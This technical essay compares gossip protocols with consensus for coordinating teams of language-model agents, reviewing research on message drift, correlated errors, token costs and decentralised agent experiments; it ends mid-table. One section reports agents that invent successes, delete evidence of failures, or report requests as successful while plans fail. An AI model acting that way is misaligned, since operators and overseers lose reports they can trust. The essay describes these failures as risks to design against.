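ScyllaDB is a database that originally followed Cassandra's design. According to its documentation, it has already moved schema changes and topology (which nodes belong to the cluster and what they own) from gossip to Raft, a consensus algorithm that relies on an elected leader, like the one DynamoDB uses. The announcement of ScyllaDB 6.0 described Raft-managed topology as fast and safe, and it has been mandatory since version 2025.2.

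Operators could now add several nodes at once, which the gossip-based system did not allow. Conflicting schema changes also stopped overwriting each other. Under gossip, two halves of a partitioned cluster could adopt different schemas, and the cluster later kept the one with the latest timestamp and lost changes made under the other.

In exchange, a majority of the nodes, called a quorum, must be reachable before anyone can change the schema or the topology. With two data centres of three nodes each, a majority is four, so if either data centre goes down, the remaining three nodes cannot make changes, not even to add replacements. ScyllaDB recommends adding a third data centre, which here needs only one node. A majority of seven is also four, so the three surviving nodes and the extra one are enough. The extra node does not have to join the ring, so it can run on a weaker machine.

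During a network partition, the smaller side can continue ordinary reads and writes wherever it can reach enough copies of the data, but its schema changes have to wait until the network recovers.

CEP-21 acknowledges that gossip is resilient, "particularly in highly fluid distributed environments", but says most Cassandra clusters are different, with at most a few thousand nodes and a low rate of change. A consensus group copes less well when members come and go quickly. The metadata service adds or removes one member at a time, and a new member has to copy the whole log before it counts as a member. If three of five members were lost at once, changes would stop until an operator intervened, whereas a gossiping group would carry on with the remaining nodes.

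Some teams of AI agents are fluid in this sense, because a program may start an agent for one task and shut it down minutes later. Such agents would make poor members of a consensus group. A few long-lived servers could keep the log for them, as the metadata service does for the rest of a Cassandra cluster. Someone would have to operate those servers, and all the agents would need to be able to reach them.

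## The 2025 proposals to run gossip beneath language-model agents

Habiba and Khan proposed gossip for AI agents in an August 2025 paper, with fluid groups like these in mind. In December, they and a third researcher, Rafflesia Khan, turned the proposal into a design in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, but neither paper tests the idea.

### What the two standards leave out

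An agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call a tool or fetch data with a request in a fixed format, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) to hand a task to another agent and follow its progress. Habiba and Khan point out that the caller must already know whom to call, so an agent cannot offer a task to whoever is free, and free agents cannot bid for it. The agents also have no shared memory whose copies converge.

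Under one 2025 proposal, agents would keep using MCP and A2A for direct requests, and would gossip in the background about how busy they are, what they can do and what they plan to do next. For example, a drone might share that it is searching Building 3 so that the others search elsewhere.

MCP and A2A do have these gaps, but they mainly define messages, and an operator can fill the gaps with a separate service such as a task queue or a database.

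To show that gossip is fast enough, Habiba and Khan give the example of 25,000 agents that converge in 15 rounds with a fan-out of three, or in under 20 seconds at one round per second. Their round count is cautious, since the formula for push gives about 11. The one-second round is more doubtful, because the example comes from documentation for Cassandra, whose nodes don't need a language model to read a message.

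### Five components and a faulty workstation

The December design adds a layer called GEACL (Gossip-Enhanced Agentic Coordination Layer) between the network and the structured protocols. Most of its five components have counterparts in older systems:

| Component | What it does | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Dissemination engine | Spreads observations, plans and capabilities by push-pull | Xerox's push-pull exchanges |
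| Peer sampling service | Keeps a short, changing list of peers | Short random membership lists |
| Semantic state store | Holds an agent's facts, task data and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) | A database's records |
| Anti-entropy reconciler | Resolves conflicts with CRDTs, vector clocks or similarity of meaning | Anti-entropy in Dynamo |
| Priority and relevance filter | Spreads urgent updates harder and suppresses routine ones | Stopping rules in rumour mongering |

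The new parts are embeddings, merging by similarity and filtering by relevance. Agents may also favour peers that are nearby or have relevant expertise. Favouring nearby peers may call for some caution, since in Xerox's simulations it slowed convergence and could leave a rumour stuck between two servers.

*A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* illustrates the design with a factory that has four agents: a robotic arm, a material handler, a quality inspector and a planner. The inspector finds an abnormal number of defects at workstation 4 and stores a record:

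```
(defect_spike, WS4, high_severity)
```

The filter gives the record priority because of the high severity. The inspector exchanges state with the material handler, and within a few rounds all four agents have the record. The arm slows to 80% of its speed, the handler reroutes parts, and the planner postpones work that depends on the workstation. The planner then uses MCP to request diagnostic data, search old logs and send a repair agent.

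The example shows how gossip and tool calls could work together, but four agents are too few to need gossip. The record has only three fields, so ordinary software could compare and merge it without embeddings.

### Tests that nobody has run

The introduction to the December paper describes benchmarks and states that their results show gossip to be "uniquely suited" to the next generation of multi-agent systems. But the experiments section only designs two tests and states that it "does not report empirical results", so the introduction's claim has no evidence behind it.

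One test would simulate a factory with five agents whose machines sometimes slow down or fail. The other would simulate ten drones and ground robots with intermittent communication links after a disaster. Both would compare direct messages alone with direct messages plus gossip, using measures such as the time to spread an alert and the number of redundant messages.

The disaster test could produce a useful result, because gossip can carry news between robots that are never connected at the same moment. The factory test is too small, since five agents can easily message one another directly. Neither test compares gossip with the most important alternatives, a planner and a shared store. The agents in both are lightweight simulated processes, which in the factory exchange short lists of numbers, so even a good result would be little evidence about agents that exchange text.

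### A formula that assumes convergence

The design measures disagreement by comparing every pair of agents. If S_i is what agent i holds and d is a distance between two states, then

```
D(t)    =  sum of d(S_i(t), S_j(t)) over all pairs of agents
D(t+1)  ≈  (1 − η) · D(t)
```

Here η depends on the fan-out, the choice of peers and the merge rule. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* concludes that convergence is guaranteed when η is between 0 and 1. But an η in that range means that disagreement shrinks by a fixed share every round, which is what needs to be proved. The paper does not derive η from the protocol.

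The formula fails even for the simplest case, one fact spreading by push among a thousand agents. Count a distance of 1 between an agent that has the fact and one that lacks it. With I informed agents, I · (1,000 − I) pairs disagree:

```
informed agents            1       2       4       500      900    1,000
pairs that disagree      999   1,996   3,984   250,000   90,000        0
```

Disagreement doubles in the first round, so η is about −1, and disagreement keeps growing until half the group has the fact. The paper's equation for the spread, dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N), implies the same thing. Its right-hand side is proportional to I(N − I), the number of pairs that disagree, so disagreement peaks when the fact spreads fastest.

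The formula does describe the end of the process, when push divides the number of uninformed agents by about 2.7 each round, which makes η about 0.63. A fixed rate also holds, on average, when nodes gossip to compute a mean, and Boyd and colleagues derived that rate from the network's structure. Nobody has derived such a rate for agents that merge text.

The factory example uses a second shortcut, which estimates the chance that an agent is still uninformed at time t as about e^(−βt). This formula leaves out the number of agents. With a thousand agents, β = 1 and t = 7, it gives 0.1%, while the paper's own equation for the spread gives 48%.

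**Merging by meaning.** Copies are certain to converge if the merge rule gives the same result whatever the order, grouping or repetition of messages. Merging by meaning can break this. Suppose an agent treats two notes as duplicates when their meanings are close, and keeps the newer one. It receives three notes, listed here from newest to oldest:

```
A    wrong dates in old files
B    wrong dates
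C    wrong dates in new files
```

A is close to B, and B is close to C, but A and C describe different faults. An agent that merges A and B first keeps A, then adds C. An agent that merges B and C first keeps B, then replaces it with A. Both agents have received the same three notes, but the second has lost C, which describes the fault in new files. The December paper concedes that frequent merges can blur distinctions, and calls CRDT-style merging of such states an open research question.

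Low disagreement also doesn't mean the agents are right, since D is zero when they all believe the same false claim. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that groups built on one model converge faster than mixed groups, but the accuracy of their conclusions depends on how capable the dominant model is.

### What retelling does to a message

A database node forwards an exact copy of an update, but an agent that passes on news in its own words writes a new text each time, and the next agent receives only that text. In push gossip among a thousand agents, the copy that first reaches an agent has travelled about five hops on average, according to the same round-by-round calculation that gives 17 rounds.

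Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news story through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompting each agent to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came within the first 20 retellings. The city's name always survived. Hedged statements had a half-life of one retelling, and percentages and quotations had half-lives of one to three. Five retellings are therefore enough to turn many tentative findings into plain statements.

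They also tested ten versions of one text, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 retellings all had settled near 4.4. If the same happens among agents, a guess and a confirmed bug will end up sounding equally likely.

Making a model's choice of words less random may reduce one kind of distortion and worsen another. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate news into another language and back, for up to 100 rounds. In one chain through Thai, a lorry driver's fine had become a bus's fine by the tenth round, and compensation for a small car by the hundredth. Less randomness and stricter prompts reduced the drift. But *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that always taking the most likely word made distortions of stated certainty 9% to 20% worse.

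Much of the loss comes from the instruction and the model. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave each agent a brief containing twelve facts and told it to reissue the whole brief. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every format tested, and all of them survived when the prompt also asked for exact numbers and names. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61% to 82% survived. Six hops is close to the five that gossip needs, so a capable model with strict instructions can probably relay a short message with little loss.

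Accurate relaying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the weak model's chains, the wrong name was still there three hops later in 83% to 100% of the chains.

Agents can relay a finished brief more easily than an understanding that is still forming. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small games with hidden rules and compared a single agent that played eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what they gained with the full history.

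Note length was only a small part of the problem, because 300 characters were enough to state all the rules. The larger part came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could read the records of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the games where it was largest. Asking for evidence or requiring a structured ledger changed little. Agents that gossip summaries of one another's summaries would probably lose knowledge in the same way.

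A planner can lose details as well. In 29 of 292 builds in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent that delegated coding to sub-agents failed to pass on a detail it had. That loss happens at one handoff, while gossip among a thousand agents involves several handoffs in a row.

### Errors that agents share

To keep false claims from spreading, Habiba and Khan suggest that an agent act on a claim only after hearing it from k different peers. This works only if the peers are independent sources. If agents forward claims that they haven't confirmed themselves, push gossip delivers about seven copies of one agent's mistake to the average agent, and three confirmations may all come from that mistake. Each claim should therefore include the name of the agent that first made it, so that others can count observers instead of messages.

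Even separate observers may make the same mistake if they run on similar models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors,

```
P(both accept)  =  p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

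Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims:

| Correlation between errors | Chance that both accept a false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 (average for different model families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (average within one family) | 4.2% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% |

The two middle correlations come from their measurements on 15 models, in which simple classifiers read the models' internal activity. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both were wrong, which depended more on accuracy. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

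Larger groups don't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated voters are worth:

```
effective votes  =  k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)          φ = average correlation between errors

9 models, φ = 0.391:    9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)  =  2.18
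3 models, φ = 0.391:    3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391)  =  1.68
```

With that correlation, any number of models is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters who agreed would almost always have been right. People often disagree on such questions too, so agents should do better with claims they can check by running a test.

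Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Pairwise correlations can also understate the risk that all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that on open-ended mathematics and code, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied.

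The models in these studies answered separately, and conversation reduces independence further. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), agents that discussed a question lost more of their variety of opinion than the same agents working alone, which had already lost 44%. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that interaction between agents writing code hid and amplified their shared errors, and that mixing models didn't remove the risk. Gossip keeps agents in constant contact, so agents meant to check a claim should probably do so before receiving their peers' opinions.

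### Agents that answer pings and are wrong

SWIM and Cassandra's detector identify failed nodes by their silence. A language-model agent can fail while still sending messages, so its peers keep it on their membership lists and keep trusting what it sends. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) lists failures of this kind, including plans that go wrong while every request is reported as successful, and agents that invent a success or delete the evidence of a failure. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a proxy that drops part of a conversation before the model receives it. The model then returns a well-formed answer with invented content, and the monitoring software counts the request as a success.

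*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one agent system that was in daily use. In four of them, the model turned error logs, stale alerts or similar leftover text in its context into confident false statements, including reports of software releases that didn't exist and made-up repair instructions for the operating system. Unlike a crash, which would have produced no message, these faults produced convincing messages that a gossip protocol would spread to the whole group.

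Groups are also poor at removing a false belief after someone has noticed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In a third of them, an agent or a check detected the fault, but the false information was never removed. Because the sample included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often groups recover. It does suggest a limit to withdrawal records like Xerox's death certificates, which help only if some agent issues one.

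An agent can also finish its work without reporting the result. In a run described in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), 98 of 554 workers passed on nothing, and the rest of the system could not distinguish this from a search that had found nothing. Requiring a closing message, even one that reports no findings, would remove the ambiguity.

The separate health reports in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* should reveal an agent that is stuck or overloaded, but they are less likely to reveal one that is confidently wrong, since it would report itself healthy. Another agent or an ordinary program has to check its work to catch the error.

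### What a round costs

Suppose that each of a thousand agents reads one message of 2,000 tokens in each of the 17 rounds that push takes with a fan-out of one:

```
1,000 agents × 2,000 tokens × 17 rounds  =  34,000,000 tokens
```

Each agent then reads 34,000 tokens if all agents have something to send in every round, as in a group that regularly exchanges its full state. If only the agents with the news send it, the group sends about 6,900 messages and reads about 14 million tokens. If the first agent messaged all the others directly, the group would read 2 million tokens.

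*Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that a text message uses tokens twice, once when the sender writes it and again when the receiver reads it. If agents rewrite the news for every call, they write another 14 million tokens.

In push gossip, about six of every seven copies are redundant, which would be a high level of waste even among current agent teams. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent code-review systems use 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, 29% to 38% of them on context that the receiving agents don't act on.

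Time is a problem too. *AGNT2* (2026) gives a median response time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for language models in production, but the slowest 1% of replies take 5 to 20 seconds or more, and agents that reason at length or use tools take longer still. At the median speed, 17 rounds take between 3 and 14 seconds. If each round has to wait for one of these slow replies, 17 rounds take between one and a half and six minutes. If agents read messages only between steps of their work, and each step takes a minute, 17 rounds take about 17 minutes, and by then the news may be out of date.

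*AGNT2* proposes a small companion program that answers heartbeats while the model is busy. The program also signs and forwards the model's answers, whether or not they are correct.

### Short records and ordinary code

Most of these costs disappear if the language model doesn't do the gossiping. A small program beside each agent can exchange records with its peers, discard duplicates and give the model only what is new. The model writes a record once, when it has something to report. For the agent that found the faulty date library, it might look like this:

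```
id            agent1-0007
observed by   agent 1, running model M, at 14:02
claim         the library returns wrong dates
scope         files from before 2020
certainty     failed in 3 of 3 runs
evidence      the test and its output
withdraws     nothing
```

The programs copy the record exactly, so the stated certainty is the same after five hops as after one. They merge records by collecting them under their identifiers, which gives the same result whatever order the records arrive in and however often they repeat. To withdraw a claim, an agent issues a new record that names the old one. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, uses the CALM theorem to explain why a shared notebook works without locks if agents only add entries to it.

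The effect on token use is large. In Zeng's experiment, messages containing twelve facts took 135 to 194 tokens, so 200 tokens is a reasonable estimate for the size of a record.

| For one item of news among 1,000 agents | Messages that models read | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads 2,000 tokens in each of 17 rounds | 17,000 | 34 million |
| Push, where only informed agents send 2,000 tokens | about 6,900 | about 14 million |
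| Programs gossip, and each model reads 2,000 tokens once | 1,000 | 2 million |
| Programs gossip, and each model reads a 200-token record once | 1,000 | 200,000 |

The last row costs 1/170 as much as the first. The programs still send redundant copies to one another, but those use only network capacity. They can reduce that traffic by sending identifiers first and full records on request, which *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes as common in modern peer-to-peer networks. The experiments in *DEI* (2026) used GossipSub, an existing protocol of this type. Each GossipSub node sends full messages to three peers, only announces them to others, and repairs its set of peers about once a second.

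Gossip also takes less time. Programs that gossip every 200 milliseconds, as HashiCorp's do, finish 17 rounds in 3.4 seconds, however long the models take to run. An agent in the middle of a step won't read the record until it finishes that step, but this doesn't delay the other agents.

Sharing records also fits Liu's finding about summaries. If agents gossip their observations, each agent has the evidence and can write its own summary instead of building on another agent's. The drawback is that the evidence accumulates. Eight games fit in one context window, but the output of a thousand agents does not, so each agent has to select what it reads.

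Short records let an agent check how many other agents observed something and which models those agents run, though the claims may still be false.

The filter that decides what each agent should read is the hardest component to implement in ordinary code. A program can sort records by fields such as topic or severity, but it relies on the agent that wrote each record to fill them in properly, and an observation's importance may become clear only after another agent's discovery. A model could judge relevance better, but it would have to read the records first, which would use some of the computation that ordinary code saves.

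## Experiments with decentralised teams of language-model agents

In the main experiments on agent teams without a planner, agents communicate with fixed neighbours, with the whole team or through a shared memory. They do not use gossip, in which each agent repeatedly contacts random peers. The results are still relevant to gossip, because agents that cannot resolve a conflict with fixed neighbours are unlikely to do better with random ones.

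### Five network problems

In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents five classical problems from distributed computing. Each agent could message only its neighbours in a fixed network, and all agents sent messages at the same time in each round. After a set number of rounds, every agent gave an answer, and the group passed only if all the answers were consistent with one another. The table gives the share of groups that passed for four of the ten models.

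| Problem | What the agents must do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All name the same value, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% | 85% | 69% |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent declares itself leader | 89% | 96% | 69% | 19% |
| Matching | Pair up, leaving no two neighbours both unpaired | 75% | 55% | 36% | 18% |
| Colouring | Each pick a group that no neighbour has picked | 62% | 58% | 32% | 14% |
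| Vertex cover | Choose coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | 73% | 40% | 16% | 8% |
| All five | | 80% | 70% | 48% | 26% |

The consensus scores probably overstate what the models can do. The agents start with no values of their own, so a group passes if all its members happen to favour 1, even if none reads a message. Small models did much worse in Berdoz and colleagues' game, where the group has to agree on a number that an honest member started with.

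Gemini 2.0 Flash also ran in groups of 20 to 100 agents. Success fell steadily as the groups grew, and at 100 agents it was close to zero on all five problems. Much of this follows from the scoring, since one wrong answer fails the whole group. Suppose each agent answers correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others:

```
  4 agents    0.95⁴     =  81% of groups pass
 16 agents    0.95¹⁶    =  44%
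100 agents    0.95¹⁰⁰   =   0.6%
```

If agents made mistakes independently, a group of 100 would need members that are right 99.3% of the time just to pass half its tests. Real agents' mistakes affect one another, so this is only a rough guide.

A few lines of ordinary code would elect a leader every time. Each agent has a unique name, and in every round it sends its neighbours the alphabetically first name it has seen. Once the alphabetically first name in the whole network has had time to spread, all the agents hold it, and its owner is the leader. This is gossip with fixed neighbours and a merge rule that always converges. The number of rounds was twice the number of hops between the two most distant agents, plus one, which is enough for this method.

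The groups lacked a shared procedure. In some transcripts the agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and in others each agent followed a strategy without ever telling its neighbours. Agents also tended to accept whatever their neighbours sent, including wrong information about the shape of the network, but some noticed when two neighbours had conflicting colours and helped them fix it.

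Two later studies suggest that better models have not removed the difficulty. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reran the AgentsNet problems with the same model and prompts and varied only the network. Only groups whose agents could all message one another reached consensus consistently. The study did not test gossip over a full membership list, which falls between full and restricted networks because any agent may contact any other, but only a few in each round. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested current frontier models in very simple settings with partners that other developers might have built. The agents still struggled, mostly because they misunderstood the coordination problem or reasoned poorly about what their partners believed.

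### Passing tasks along without a planner

*AgentNet* (NeurIPS 2025) is a different project, despite the similar name. Instead of having a planner assign work, its agents pass tasks to one another along a network that has no loops and whose links change with demand. Each agent keeps a searchable memory of past work, so it gradually specialises. The paper reports better efficiency, adaptability and scalability than centralised systems.

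AgentNet tests coordination without a central planner, but it doesn't test gossip, because passing on a task aims to get it to one suitable agent, while gossip aims to spread information to every agent. AgentNet also lists fault tolerance as a benefit of its design. The design has no central planner to lose in a crash, but a task may still be lost if the agent holding it crashes and no other agent has a copy.

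Yang, Peng and colleagues, in *Unlocking the Potential of Decentralized LLM-based MAS*, claim that when one agent fails in a decentralised team, the others carry on seamlessly. This is a position paper, and it does not test the claim experimentally. Its proposed design keeps an orchestrator that splits up tasks but no longer handles private data. If the orchestrator crashed, new work could still stop.

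### Telling neighbours what would change a decision

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to gossip. Each agent sends its neighbours its decision and a note on how that decision would change if conditions changed. A shop might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. The neighbours merge these notes into a few shared variables, which influence their next decisions and notes, so information travels hop by hop.

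The comparison agents shared their decisions and reasoning in free text, as agents using A2A can. All agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for 20 rounds, with three to five trials per setting.

| Game | Agents and links | Decisions and free text | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain hit by a jump in demand | 4 to 8 in a line | total cost of $7,300 | $4,251 |
| Fishing companies sharing one stock | 12, all linked | stock declines rapidly | stock stays viable two seasons longer |
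| Friends settling on a time and price for a film | 20, with all or only some links | at most 35% agree | 70% to 75% agree |

The paper's headline gain of 41% to 100% matches the results in the first and third games, but in the fishing game the improvements were between 16% and 29%, and the fish stock still eventually collapsed.

The film game does not show that talking to neighbours is enough, because after neighbours exchange notes, the protocol takes the median of every agent's values as the next proposal. Some component therefore has to collect all the values each round, which lets information cross the network in one step. The comparison group used the same consensus rule, so the extra notes probably did cause the gain, but the median step may explain why sparse networks did nearly as well as full ones.

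The result for 200 agents is also weak. The chart behind it projects how many rounds a group of that size would need, and the paper gives the range as 3 to 9 rounds in one place and 3 to 15 in another. The timing measurements are more useful. The network was hardly a bottleneck at 200 agents, where exchanging the notes took 3% of the running time, the models' computation took 38%, and waiting took the rest.

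The supply chain's cost was 9% lower when a language model merged the notes as text than when a formula merged them as numbers, which is some evidence against leaving all merging to ordinary code. Text may have worked better because it can record that a jump in demand looks temporary, but there were so few trials that the difference may be due to chance. Chopra and colleagues also assume that agents are honest and act in step, and a gossiping group could not count on either.

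### Free notes, joint actions

In *CoAct* (ICML 2026), agents can search and calculate on their own, and they write short notes to a shared memory whenever they find something that matters to the others. They must agree on any action that changes the outside world before taking it. The two agents that each email the same customer would have to settle on one email before sending it.

This is close to the distinction in the CALM theorem, although Meiklejohn remarked in April 2026 that nobody working on language models had yet formally made that connection.

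CoAct was tested on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and helping users with tasks that alter records. Its teams did better than a single agent, agents working in parallel without communicating, and agents talking freely. They also used tokens more efficiently than the agents that talked freely. Adding agents or using a stronger model did not always help. The experiments tested teams that shared notes through a common store, though gossip could carry the notes instead.

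*CodeCRDT* lets agents write code together without locks or messages. Each agent watches a shared document that merges edits with CRDTs, data types whose copies always converge. In 600 trials on six tasks, the copies converged every time and no merge failed. The agents finished up to 21.1% sooner on some tasks and up to 39.4% later on others. The merged document can still contain two functions that contradict each other.

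Papers often use "decentralised" for designs like these, in which no agent is in charge but all of them depend on one store. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, for example, replaces the orchestrator with a task queue and a shared record of verified results. Such a team can survive the loss of any agent, but like any other group with a shared store, it is vulnerable if the store fails.

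### Central, decentralised and independent teams compared

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In a central team, an orchestrator hands out work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, every agent debates with every other for several rounds. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some messages between peers. The main comparison used teams of up to four agents.

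In the table, +80.8% means that the team scored 63.1% where one agent scored 34.9%.

| Tasks | One agent's score | Central | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

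In the sixth set, tasks on a computer's command line, central teams did 19.2% worse than one agent and independent teams 1.7% better.

The type of task mattered far more than the presence of a planner. Financial analysis splits naturally, because one agent can read news about regulation, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effects on its operations. In Minecraft, making a wall means looking up a recipe, placing six blocks and crafting, and each step depends on the one before. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third did anything necessary. Their messages used up the budget they needed for thinking.

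Decentralised teams beat central ones on three of the five sets in the table and lost on two. On average, Kim and colleagues report success rates of 47.7% for decentralised teams, 46.3% for central teams and 46.6% for a single agent. These averages seem to cover only four of the six sets, since the single agent's scores on all six average 45.5%. The software and command-line sets had only 20 tasks each, so each score on them has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Small teams therefore lose little by working without a planner, but often do little better than a single agent.

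**How errors spread.** Kim and colleagues also give factors for error amplification: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for central. It is easy to read these as failure rates, but they are estimates, taken from the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. One agent failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could fail more than 1.87 times as often. The reported averages give much smaller ratios:

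```
team's failure rate / one agent's failure rate

independent       63.0 / 53.4  =  1.18
central           53.7 / 53.4  =  1.01
decentralised     52.3 / 53.4  =  0.98
```

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, and in their statistical model the larger factors did not predict success after controlling for the other measures of coordination. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 with a theorem about independent teams. If each of n agents makes an error with probability p, and any one error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n·p. A team of four can therefore fail at most four times as often as one agent, so the 17.2 must measure something other than the ratio of failure rates.

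Independent agents left out necessary context in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. The rates for contradictions were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1% respectively. Peers that check one another's work seem to catch most of the errors an orchestrator would.

A hub can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked false claims through teams with different networks and found that they saturated teams with a hub quickly and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. The paper models this much like an epidemic:

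```
s(t+1)  ≈  ((1 − δ)·I + β·A) · s(t)

s = each agent's chance of holding the error        A = who hears whom
β = chance that the error passes along a link       δ = chance that an agent drops it
I = the identity matrix
```

The error grows at first if β times the largest eigenvalue of A exceeds δ. Adding links never lowers that eigenvalue. This fits Kim and colleagues' results if what matters is whether the hub checks what it receives. An orchestrator that compares answers can stop a mistake, while one that only relays messages can send it to everyone in a single step.

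**Team size.** Across all the teams, the number of reasoning turns grew faster than the number of agents:

```
turns  =  2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724          10 agents: about 157, against 7 for one agent
```

In a debate where every agent messages every other, the number of messages grows quickly as agents are added. Gossip with a fixed fan-out should avoid that growth, so we can't tell from these results how a gossiping team would scale. In a side test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

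The finding best supported by statistical checks is that teams stop helping once one agent can solve about 45% of the tasks alone. Models have improved greatly since these tests, so fewer tasks probably fall below that threshold now. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) extends the work to agents that deal with a user while they act, and concludes that for them "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design". Neither study covers jobs too big for one agent to finish in a reasonable time, which are the jobs companies use their largest teams for.

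### How the largest teams are organised

Anthropic's team of a lead and 999 helpers worked on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The company had already produced one such proof in September 2026, with dozens of agents and a researcher who directed them for 11 days. Martin and colleagues write that early attempts at that proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. A shared task graph solved this problem by linking each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement further or ask which pieces were ready to work on.

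The team of 1,000 did without that graph and without a researcher's direction. It had 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline and general tools:

```
lead         splits the problem and assigns parts to the helpers
helpers      claim tasks, write proofs and check with the lead if a task is unclear
database     holds tasks and notes; its transactions handle many agents writing at once
Git          holds the proofs; a grader checks each one that reaches the main branch
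gateway      carries every request between an agent and the database, Git or the model
```

The helpers had no direct connections to one another, so they shared information only through the database or Git. Each agent had its own virtual machine. When agents shared one machine, it ran short of memory, disk or processing power at about 100 agents, and the team had to stop or restart more than half of the runs of that size.

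The run took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The difference can't be credited to team organisation alone, because the agents ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The job also suits a large team unusually well because it splits into many pieces and a computer checks every proof. Few jobs have such a checker, which keeps one agent's false claim from entering the finished work as a proved result.

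This organisation is still hierarchical. The software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going, which suggests that much depended on that one agent. Smaller teams often add direct contact between helpers. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes Claude Code teams in which a lead delegates to teammates that work in parallel and also coordinate with one another. Cursor also moved towards hierarchy when it replaced equal agents with planners and workers. In each case a lead divides the work, and gossip would at most replace the notes.

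### Crashing agents and losing messages

These accounts describe successful runs and do not show what a team does when a member stops working. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) tested this by terminating agents at random while they worked. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and one set of tasks was to write programs with a graphical interface. The table shows the share of tasks that each system completed.

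| System | No crashes | Random crashes |
|---|---|---|
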